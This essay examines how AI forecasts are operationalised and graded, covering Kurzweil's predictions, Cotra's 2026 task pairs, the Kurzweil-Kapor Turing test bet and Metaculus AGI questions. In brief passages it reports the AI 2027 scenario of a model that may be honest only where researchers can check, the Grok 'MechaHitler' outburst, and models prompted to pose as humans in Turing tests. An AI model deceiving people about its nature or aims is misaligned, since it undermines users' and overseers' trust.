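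Even finding the forecasts in Kokotajlo's scenario took judgement. The grader found 33 for the years 2022 to 2024, then asked OpenAI's model o3-mini to search the same text. The model listed 29, and the grader accepted 23 of them, including two the grader had missed. In one case the model combined separate claims about a system's size, cost and training time into a single forecast. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would still have to choose how finely to divide the text into forecasts.

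### The forecasts for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. The share rated at least weakly true fell from 43 percent for the 2009 forecasts to 24 percent for the 2019 ones, or from 48 to 26 percent excluding undecided answers. Forecasting twenty years ahead is harder than forecasting ten, and Kurzweil made bolder predictions for the later date.

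With more volunteers, Armstrong could also measure how much they disagreed. He scored the verdicts from 1 for true to 5 for false and calculated the standard deviation for each statement. It would be 0 if everyone agreed and 2 if half said "true" and half said "false". The average standard deviation was 0.97, so verdicts on a typical statement were about one point from their mean.

The volunteers agreed completely on only five statements, all of which they called false. These were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing simulation of touch. Splitting the forecasts into separate statements probably hurt Kurzweil here, because one mistaken expectation about virtual reality was counted as false five times. The widest disagreement, at 1.7, was over a forecast that computing would be "everywhere", so that lacking a computer would "rarely"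 be a problem for a student. The volunteers probably had similar beliefs about schools in 2019 but disagreed about what "everywhere" and "rarely" require.

Luu prefers to average the verdicts on each statement and then round to the nearest grade. By this method only 3 of the 105 statements were true, which is 3 percent rather than 12. It also reduces the share of plainly false statements, from 52 percent to about 30, because averaging moves verdicts towards the middle. If eight volunteers call a statement true and two call it weakly false, the average is 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true", a verdict that none of them gave. Luu acknowledges that other ways of combining the votes are reasonable.

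Luu also graded Kurzweil's forecasts and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7 percent. This doesn't contradict the volunteers' 43 percent, because Luu used a Wikipedia list of forecasts for many different years and read them strictly.

### Cotra's ten tasks

Kurzweil left other people to work out what his forecasts were, but Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, attached probabilities to specific tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists her third among 421 participants in a survey forecasting AI's progress in 2025. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she chose five fields and named two tasks in each that AI could not yet do. In each field, she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of doing the harder one.

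She scored all ten on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | In August | Harder task (20%) | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
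| Video | Make a four-minute film with a fairly coherent plot | Close | Make a longer film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably met | Make a game as good as a named classic | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

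The pairs show whether progress is faster or slower than she expected. If an AI that can do the harder task can always do the easier one, her figures imply a 20 percent chance of both, a 60 percent chance of only the easier one and a 20 percent chance of neither. The pairs are useful only if the two tasks differ enough in difficulty. Cotra later decided that her two video tasks were too similar, because making four good minutes may be most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film.

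Ten tasks are too few to show whether her probabilities were right. Even if each of the five easier tasks had an independent 80 percent chance, AI would do all five about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> = 0.33). The August scores were also provisional, since AI might still do more of the tasks by 31 December.

Several verdicts depended on details that Cotra had not settled in January. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May after several months of play, and Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours. Cotra thought a ten-year-old would need roughly as long as Fable. She then compared how much computation a child's brain and an AI model use, which put the AI well ahead. Readers of the January forecast could not have known that she would use this comparison, though it may be the fairest one.

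The harder game task changed between the two posts. In January the AI had to match a top player after "some time" to learn the game. In August it had to match a top player who had played for 50 hours, which is more precise and probably easier. The change didn't affect the verdict, because the AI agents Cotra knew of were far below either standard. In one project, agents using software built specially for the game won 6 of 10 games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher.

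Grading the birthday party depended on whether "can" requires that somebody has done it. Fable thought an AI had probably organised a party without anyone reporting it. Sol disagreed, and Cotra leaned towards Sol before settling on "unclear". She was sure about the wedding, because she would have heard if an AI had planned one from start to finish. A lack of reports is better evidence there, since a wedding planned by AI is more likely to make news than a child's party.

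In January, Cotra said that where a task was too expensive to test, she would rely on the judgment of friends who understood what AI could do. By August, the AI models Fable and Sol were doing much of this judging. Asking them for examples was a better test than asking for an opinion. Fable's first answer was that AI had managed the four-minute film, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

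### Finding a proof or writing the paper

The harder mathematics task was to "write a paper that could get published" in a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science, starting "from scratch". By August AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had confirmed them. Cotra concluded that AI had done the task and said so on X. Several people replied that the agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper by themselves. She then called the forecast ambiguous but felt that AI had met it in spirit, because in January she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

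If the task was to find a publishable result, the AI could leave the write-up to a mathematician and still succeed. Producing the paper would also require the AI to explain why the question mattered, how the result related to earlier work and how the proof went, clearly enough for a referee to follow.

Cotra's wording favours the reading that requires a paper. A collection of verified proofs is not a paper, and for the easier task she wrote "solve" rather than "write". But she put the harder task under "Math" and paired it with an Olympiad problem, which suggests that she wanted to test mathematical ability rather than prose. Both readings are reasonable, but a judge who follows the wording when it is clear would have to say that AI had not yet been shown to do the task. In August, Cotra thought AI agents wrote so poorly that they might still fail the version that requires a paper at the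 end of the year.

Like Dreyfus with his remark about chess, Cotra explained what she had meant only later, but her explanation, unlike his, counted against her own forecast. She had given the task only about a 20 percent chance, so accepting that AI had done it made her look too cautious. That is a reason to believe her, though someone who had bet against the task because of her wording could still refuse to pay.

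Even under the easier reading, someone has to judge whether the forecast came true. Proof-checking software can confirm that a theorem is true, but top journals reject many true theorems because they are not interesting enough. Because the wording is "could get published," graders don't have to wait for the journals, which can take a year or more to decide, but someone has to guess what the journals would decide.

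Cotra could have avoided the problem by asking two questions: whether three named editors think a result that AI found without human hints is important enough for their journals, and whether referees would accept a manuscript that no human had edited. An AI might then get "yes" for the result and "no" for the manuscript, which is more informative than a single "ambiguous".

### Why testable tasks make AI look better

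Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. In January she had also given a 10 percent chance that AI would take over nearly all AI research and development by the end of the year. In August she was reluctant to raise that figure automatically. She explained in a footnote that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, "which also makes them disproportionately easier for AI systems".

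She did not say why, but there are two likely reasons. When a task is easy to describe, the description contains most of what the AI needs to know. And when success is easy to recognise, developers can score huge numbers of attempts and train the AI on the results. An Olympiad problem is easy to describe and easy to score. Someone planning a wedding has to find out what the couple want, notice when a caterer has not answered the question, and decide whose feelings matter most in the seating plan. All this is hard to put in a prompt and hard to score.

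Forecasters want tasks with these advantages because clear tasks make good resolution criteria, so a set of testable forecasts will probably contain too many of the tasks that AI is best at. Suppose 30 percent of the tasks in some job are easy to specify, and AI can do 80 percent of those but only 20 percent of the rest. AI can then do 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38 percent of the job. If a forecaster takes nine of every ten questions from the easily specified tasks, AI will succeed on 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 percent of the questions. The total would make AI look almost twice as capable as it is, even if every question were clear and every answer correct.

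Individual forecasts can still be right despite this bias. A forecaster who knows that Olympiad problems suit AI can give a higher probability that AI will solve them and be well calibrated. The mistake is to treat success on the test tasks as a measure of progress on everything else.

The bias gets worse if graders drop the unclear cases. A birthday party is messier than an Olympiad problem and so more likely to be graded "unclear", and leaving out unclear tasks tilts the score further towards tidy ones.

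Cotra's results fit her explanation fairly well. AI was far ahead of her expectations in mathematics and about on schedule in logistics. But this compares only a few tasks, and it measures progress against her expectations, so she might simply have underestimated AI in mathematics.

In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right on two of five AI benchmarks and reasonably close on two others. Forecasters did worse on effects in the wider world. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached about $30 billion. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. Epoch AI points out that, unlike real research, benchmark tasks tend to be "clean", with quick feedback and few things happening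 at once.

Revenue grew faster than even people optimistic about AI had expected, so we shouldn't assume that the real world always lags behind the benchmarks. The selection effect is a reason to doubt that benchmark scores represent everything else, but we can't use it to work out how large the error is for a particular outcome, or even be sure of its direction.

Some claims are so hard to specify that they never get graded. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent within a few years. In early 2026 the project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The simple average of the 15 forecasts was 75 percent, but seven of them concerned computing power, and the project did not want one topic to dominate. It judged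 most of the claims without numbers to be on schedule. One reader complained that nobody could grade the claims about alignment, meaning whether an AI has the aims its developers intended, because "the model was aligned" cannot be checked until something goes wrong. The complaint is a little too broad. The project had also predicted that ordinary use would produce no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and it conceded that the "MechaHitler" outburst by xAI's chatbot Grok might count against that prediction, though users had partly provoked it. But a model can go a year without an incident and still have the wrong aims. In the scenario, the company's own researchers cannot tell whether their model is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things they can check.

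## The Kurzweil-Kapor bet: writing rules for the Turing test

Kurzweil was more careful with a forecast for 2029 than he had been with his forecasts for 2009. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029 (Kapor, 2002, *Bet 1*), and they published the rules. The Long Now Foundation, which runs a website for long-term bets, administers the wager, and the $20,000 stake will go to the winner's chosen charity.

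### What Turing left open

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

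This operationalization is incomplete. Turing did not fix the length of the questioning or the skill of the interrogator, and he never estimated how often interrogators fail to tell a man from a woman. In the same paper, he forecast that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. People often treat these figures as his pass mark, but an interrogator who is right 70 percent of the time can still tell people from machines fairly well.

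Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, filled the gaps in consultation with Kapor.

| Question | Turing in 1950 | The bet |
|---|---|---|
| How long is the conversation? | Five minutes, in the forecast only | Two hours for each judge with each candidate |
| Who judges? | An "average interrogator", in the forecast only | Three people chosen by a committee |
| Who are the human opponents? | One person | Three people ("foils") unknown to the judges |
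| What counts as a pass? | The interrogator is wrong as often as with a man and a woman | Two conditions, on verdicts and on rankings |
| What may enter? | A digital computer | Any nonbiological intelligence |

The definitions guard against changes Kurzweil expected by 2029. A "Human" is a biological person as the term was understood in 2001, without genetic enhancement or help from machine intelligence, whether implanted or external. The more sensible reading is that judges and foils may not use machine help during the test, though read literally, the rule might disqualify anybody who has learned something from a chatbot. A "Computer" may imitate neurons but may not contain living ones, so a machine made of brain tissue, which Searle might have taken more seriously, could not enter.

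Kurzweil and Kapor each get a seat on the committee, or can send someone else. They choose a third member, and if they can't agree, the foundation picks someone with a middle position. The committee appoints the judges and foils and writes the detailed procedures. Kapor imagined "a smart judge bent on exposing" the machine, and Kurzweil wrote of a competent judge, but the rules don't require the judges to know anything about AI. The third member may therefore strongly influence how hard the test is.

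Kurzweil and Kapor can change the general rules by agreement, but only if the rules turn out to be inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent of "determining human-level intelligence in a machine". If either man is unavailable, the committee decides. The contracts on North Korea's missile lacked this kind of fallback. But "unfair" is vague, and while both men are available, either can block a change that would make him lose the bet.

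### Verdicts and rankings

In each trial the three judges chat by text with the computer and the three foils, which takes 24 hours of interviews in all. Everyone tries to seem human, and anyone may invent a life story. Each judge then calls each candidate human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

- **Verdicts:** at least two of the three judges call it human.
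- **Rankings:** its median rank, the middle one of its three, equals or beats the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

A computer can meet the condition on verdicts but fail the one on rankings. In this invented trial, each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine.

| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
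| Ines | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Omar | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ruth | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Judge A takes Ines for the machine and Judge B takes Omar, so the computer has fooled two judges. But its median rank ties with Ines's and falls below Omar's and Ruth's, so it has matched only one foil and fails. If Judge A had swapped the computer and Omar in the ranking, Omar's median would have dropped to 2 and the computer would have passed.

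The condition on rankings is hard to meet even for a machine that judges cannot distinguish from a person. Suppose the judges rank the candidates at random, again calling only the lowest-ranked one a machine. Across all possible sets of rankings, the computer has a 9 in 16 chance, or about 56 percent, of meeting both conditions, so it would fail nearly half of its trials.

The rules also do not specify how many of a session's trials, of which there must be at least three, the computer has to pass. If the trials are independent, the perfect imitation has a 92 percent chance of passing at least one of three, a 59 percent chance of passing at least two and an 18 percent chance of passing all three. The committee can set the number in its detailed procedures, and should do so before anyone has seen a result.

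### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at a contest it had organised. The Daily Dot reported that the program fooled the judges 33 percent of the time in five-minute conversations, above the threshold of 30 percent. The threshold came from a forecast by Turing, which the contest used as a pass mark.

*Ray Kurzweil and others say Turing test not passed* reports that the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old writing in a second language. This gave the judges an innocent explanation for its clumsy English and gaps in knowledge. The Reading result could not settle the bet anyway, because the conversations were 1/24 of the required length and the program fooled a third of the judges instead of the required two thirds.

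*How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that when the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet, Kapor replied "Not at all". That was to be expected, since he would otherwise have lost. It is more telling that Kurzweil, who would have won, also declined to claim victory, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014).

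### GPT-4.5 and the longer tests

Two cognitive scientists, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, have produced much stronger evidence. They began with a simpler version of the test, in which each participant talked to one partner for five minutes and decided whether it was human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they reported that participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time and real people to be human only 67 percent of the time.

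In 2025 Jones and Bergen released an experiment closer to Turing's game, and a scientific journal published it in 2026. Participants questioned a person and a machine side by side for five minutes and then picked the one they thought was human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 284 people took part, each for eight rounds. Some models were told to play an introverted student who was into internet culture. Participants picked GPT-4.5 with this persona as the human in 73 percent of its rounds, and Meta's Llama model with the same persona in 56 percent, according to *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026). They picked ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 percent.

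GPT-4.5 easily did better than Turing forecast. But the interrogators split five minutes between two partners, while a judge in the bet spends two hours with each partner. They also compared the machine with one person rather than three, and the bet's committee wasn't involved.

If people could not tell GPT-4.5 from a human, they would pick it as the human about half the time. They picked it 73 percent of the time, so they were evidently responding to a real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. A judge with two hours might learn to interpret that difference correctly.

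Hager and colleagues, who include Jones, show that the transcripts do contain clues about which speaker is human. They gave 557 pairs of these conversations to automated judges. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, picked the human 89 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 78 percent, compared with 55 percent for the human interrogators. The bet's definition of "Human" would stop a judge from pasting the chat into a detector.

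Hager and colleagues also found that longer conversations were not simply easier to judge, but all of them came from five-minute rounds, so we can infer little from this about two-hour conversations. Jones and Bergen ran a separate replication with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 as well as Llama, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. Those conversations were still only an eighth as long as the bet requires.

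Other experiments in 2026 varied the language and the medium. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for the model. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, and the model met the pass mark set in advance. The result is imprecise because there were so few games. Even judges who are right 60 percent of the time would get 17 or fewer of the 33 decided games right about one time in five. Machines did much worse at speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best English-speaking system to be human 38 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for real speakers. The bet allows only text, so a machine could win it without being able to pass as human in speech.

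As of December 2026, nobody appears to have held or scheduled a session under the bet's own rules. The creator of the prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* specified that only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation would count.

### Too clever, or never taught to pretend

Turing saw that a machine might think well and still lose his game because it was bad at seeming human. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine pretending to be a man could give itself away by fast and accurate arithmetic. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing accepted that the game might be weighted too heavily against the machine, but argued that this need not trouble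 us if a machine could play it well anyway. In his view, passing would still be good evidence of intelligence.

The bet has the same asymmetry. A computer that answers expert questions in law, medicine and Finnish grammar within seconds will be easy to spot unless it hides what it can do. Kurzweil (2002) pointed out in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* that an invented life story is harder to defend than a real one, so a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass for human.

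A machine also needs to be told or trained to pretend to be human. GPT-4.5 seemed more human than people when a few lines of instructions gave it a persona, but PsyPost reports that it won only 36 percent of its rounds without them. Jones has called the test a "game about lying for the models". Some commenters on *AGI When?*, a related prediction market, worried that AI companies would not train their models to deceive, and that Kurzweil could therefore lose the bet even if machines became as intelligent as he expected.

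Kurzweil could then ask to change the rules, arguing that they no longer matched Turing's intent. Kapor could fairly reply that Turing knew about the handicap and kept the game as it was, and that Kapor's own argument was about impersonation from the start. One commenter on the market made much the same point, that neither Turing nor Kapor had thought intelligence alone would be enough.

### Do the rules favor either man?

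Kapor argued that human thinking depends on having a body, feelings and awareness. He wrote that most of what people know from experience is tacit and has never been written down, so a machine can't learn it from books. A good judge would therefore expose the computer by asking about ordinary human life. LeCun later made a similar argument about the object on the table. Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially and scientists to copy the brain's methods within thirty years. He also thought no set of tricks could pass a properly designed test without fully human-level intelligence.

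The experiments so far count against Kapor's argument, because models trained largely on text have impersonated people well enough to win short games. They are weaker evidence for Kurzweil's argument, because the developers did not build those models by scanning brains. If he wins the bet, he may still have been wrong about how computers would come to pass the test. Judges could test Kapor's reason more directly by recording which questions exposed the computer.

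The rules favor Kapor in any single trial, because the interviews are long and even a perfect imitation has only slightly better than even odds of passing. But over the life of the bet they favor Kurzweil, who needs only one successful session, while Kapor needs every computer to fail until the end of 2029. Kurzweil can also call for a session and choose the computer, so he can pick a model that is good at pretending to be human.

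That advantage matters little unless somebody calls an early session. Whoever does has to pay for it, and at least 72 hours of interviews is a lot to organise for a $20,000 bet. The foundation doesn't have to hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. Forecasters therefore have to predict the organisers' behaviour as well as the progress of AI. Barnett's (2020) question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*, stood at 85 percent for Kurzweil in October 2025. The prediction market on the bet had him at 60 percent that July.

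## Defining general AI: a four-part forecasting question and two survey wordings

Kurzweil and Kapor chose a single test to stand for human-level intelligence. A question on Metaculus combines four. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked forecasters to estimate when somebody would publicly describe one AI system that can do all of these things:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former annual contest for chatbots.
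- Score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. In "The piano would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" means the piano. Change "wide" to "narrow" and "it" means the door.
- Do better than three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT papers.
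- Learn the 1980s Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", a requirement meant to exclude four separate programs combined. For example, it must be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays a video game.

An earlier version of the page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has the same four tests but no "weakly" in its title. Its author already acknowledged that AGI was hard to define and that the tests set a somewhat lower bar than a separate question about matching humans. Adding "weakly" brought the title closer to what the tests measure.

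### What AI had done by late 2026

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, posted that AI had met three of the four criteria. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. The question requires a single system to meet all four criteria, but Mollick named three different systems. That may not matter much, since a newer model can probably do whatever the older ones did. But the individual claims are also less certain than his list suggests.

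GPT-3 did not reach 90 percent on Winogrande, the set of Winograd schemas that the question gives as an example. OpenAI reported scores of about 78 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 and 87.5 percent for GPT-4 in 2023. A Google model passed 90 percent in 2022 after training on this kind of problem, but it was not a general system. Today's leading models would almost certainly pass, but their developers have largely stopped publishing the score because they have moved on to harder tests.

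GPT-4's SAT score was high enough to meet the criterion. OpenAI reported 700 points out of 800, better than almost nine students in ten. But the criterion also requires that the model was trained on fewer than ten SAT papers. OpenAI has not published a count for GPT-4, and a model that has read much of the web has probably seen more than that. Taken literally, the criterion may exclude every leading model, however good it is at mathematics. The limit was a sensible precaution in 2020, when a high score might have come from memorising old papers. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. OpenAI had also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and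 said that a stronger internal model had found it and Astra had checked it. Such systems can clearly do school mathematics, but the criterion still requires them to take the SAT.

The Turing test is harder to judge. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on LessWrong, describes the contest's finals. In each of four rounds, four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes, with a new pair each round. To win silver, a program had to fool half the judges. The post calls this the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, in which a judge who finds a weak spot can keep pressing on it. As in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet, even a perfect imitation would sometimes lose by bad luck. If each judge has to guess, the chance of fooling at least two of the four is 11 in 16, or 69 percent, so it is unclear what "reliably" could require.

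GPT-4.5's results came from five-minute conversations with ordinary members of the public. Metaculus's administrators had already ruled that such judges were not good enough. They pointed out that judges in past Loebner contests had tested the chatbots with Winograd schemas, and concluded that the criterion required an adversarial test by reasonably well-informed judges. By that ruling, Mollick's verdict on the Turing test was premature.

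### A game that nobody plays

In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer climbs ladders, jumps over skulls and collects keys in an underground maze. Points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback. A hundred hours of play at 60 frames a second is 21.6 million frames. Uber's AI laboratory made the breakthrough on this game in 2018 with a program called Go-Explore, which needed billions of frames.

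Forecasters expected quick progress. Ninety of them answered Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017), and their estimate was June 2019. By January 2022, the highest score from a program without built-in knowledge of the game was about 43,800 points, roughly half of what forecasters had predicted in Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) reports that this was still the highest score in February 2023, although forecasters had predicted 1.08 million by then.

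A record that stands for a year can mean that the task is very hard or that people have stopped trying. By 2023 much of the field had turned to language models, and AI agents have since finished much longer games. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents told to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, in a newly generated world. The agents wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. Earlier, in September, GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game Portal in about 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*).

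Neither run would satisfy the Atari criterion, even if a judge accepted a different game. The Minecraft agents acted through a library of code, so they did not have to play from the screen with standard controls. Astra received the player's position along with its screenshots, and the game paused while it thought. Pausing might be acceptable, because the criterion limits only the hours of play, but the position data would break the rule about visual input.

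Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are more relevant. In this benchmark, an agent explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. A leading model could probably manage Montezuma's Revenge with some engineering, but these results don't prove it, because the game also requires well-timed jumps. Nobody appears to have published a run that meets the conditions.

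### Conditions joined by "and"

In October 2026 the question was still open. Metaculus gave a median of 3 September 2027 from about 1,800 forecasters.

When a forecasting question joins conditions with "and", it is met only once the last condition is. If each of four independent conditions has a 50 percent chance of being true by the end of 2027, the chance that all four are true by then is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6 percent. Each would need a chance of about 84 percent for the joint probability to reach 50 percent. In practice, the joint probability is higher than independence implies because better models help with all the conditions, so they tend to come true together. But better models don't ensure that someone will be interested enough to run a particular test. If AI can already do everything on the list and there is a 50 percent chance that anyone will run the last test by a given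 date, the forecast for that date is 50 percent, which reflects the habits of researchers and hobbyists rather than the abilities of AI.

The history of the forecast fits this account. In July 2023 the median was January 2026, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). In October 2025 it was 17 October 2027. The expected date of "weakly general" AI moved about twenty months later while AI went from passing school exams to answering open questions in research mathematics. Some forecasters in 2023 may have been too optimistic about the Turing test, but a measure of progress should not move backwards during such a period.

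The October 2026 forecast also gave a one-in-four chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of those forecasts may have been out of date, but they could also be right, because the official date is the day a qualifying system's abilities became public, and judges may recognise only later that the system qualified.

Anthony's rules accept a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. A developer could therefore close the question quickly by running the four tests or just vouching for the result, but none has. Developers have little reason to, since passing a 2016-level school exam and an old Atari game would not impress anyone who had seen Astra's FrontierMath score.

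### How criteria age

All four tests looked like reasonable milestones in 2020, but they haven't held up equally well. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, in a format without judges. Anthony's wording still works because it requires a test "of the type" that would win silver. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) was less careful, because it depended on the contest itself awarding the medal. It opened in September 2021, two years after the last contest, and closed about a month later as "ambiguous". The Winograd test fell out of use because it had become easy. The limit on SAT papers became nearly impossible to check once companies trained on much of the web and stopped describing their data. Interest in the Atari game faded before anybody met the limit of 100 hours.

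The ruling on judges kept a five-minute chat with strangers from counting as a Loebner final. The administrators made it before GPT-4.5 existed, so they could not have been trying to rescue a failed forecast. But it appeared in a comment, separate from the criteria, and made the test harder than some readers had assumed. One commentator wrote that most of his uncertainty came from not knowing whether he had understood the criteria.

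A writer can prepare for this when drafting the question. The criteria could let a judge replace a discontinued test with a harder test of the same ability, such as research mathematics instead of the SAT. They could also name someone to run any test that nobody else runs. The computing for the Portal run would have cost about $571 at list prices, so an attempt on Montezuma's Revenge need not be expensive.

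### The harder question

A second Metaculus question omits the word "weakly" and covers the first "general" AI system. Parts of its wording appear on Longterm Wiki and in a related Manifold prediction market, *When will the first general AI system*.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Loebner-type test by text | Two-hour test with text, images and audio, by judges instructed to expose the machine |
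| Knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas | At least 75% in every subject of the exam set MMLU, and 90% on average |
| Technical skill | SAT mathematics, 75th percentile | 90% on the programming problems in APPS, at the first attempt |
| Action | Montezuma's Revenge | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent |
| Who can do it | A typical college-educated person | At least some people |
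| Median in October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Median in October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

During the year, the median date for the harder question moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the median for the easier one moved only six weeks earlier. Forecasters were evidently responding to AI's progress, but it had little effect on their forecasts for the easier question because that date depended mostly on when a test would take place.

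The harder question fixes one fault of the easier one but has others. It accepts a single demonstration of passing the Turing test, instead of requiring a system to pass "reliably", provided that the administrators think the test well designed. It also requires a score of at least 75 percent in every subject of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they checked. A system that knew virology perfectly could therefore score below 75 percent, and this one bad answer key could keep the question from resolving as yes.

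The robot condition is likely to be the last of the four to be met. A system that automated every office job but couldn't do physical work would not count as general AI under this definition. This makes the question much more relevant to people who expect general AI to do physical work than to those who care about AI that can do research.

The four conditions are strict, but the rules for proving them are lenient. Manifold's copy accepts a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the author and two experts he picks. Any one of these is enough, so a loose statement from a company could settle the question without a demonstration that the system passes all four tests.

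A system could also pass without being general, which would be a spurious resolution. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous* makes this argument about the easier question. A developer could take an existing language model and give it extra training on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the Atari game. The same network would do all three and could explain its answers, so it would count as unified, but the extra training might make it worse at everything else. This seems less likely now because general models can do most of the list without special preparation. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76 percent chance that the system that settles the harder question will not deserve to be called AGI, though there were only seven traders.

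### The date without the criteria

People who quote these dates rarely quote the criteria. For example, Halstead (2022) assessed the risks of climate change and compared them with other dangers in *Climate change & longtermism*. His summary states that forecasters on Metaculus expected AI "better than humans at all relevant tasks" in 2042.

A reader asked Halstead how he had got this from the question's criteria. Halstead answered that he had thought this was what AGI meant. He agreed that the criteria didn't state it but thought they implied it, and he asked whether he should change the report. The reader replied that it depended on whether forecasters had answered the written criteria or the general "vibe" of the question. He expected the criteria to matter quite a bit, and he wanted a more careful sentence. He added that Halstead might still be right if the criteria were close to the ordinary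 meaning of AGI, but that this needed a separate argument.

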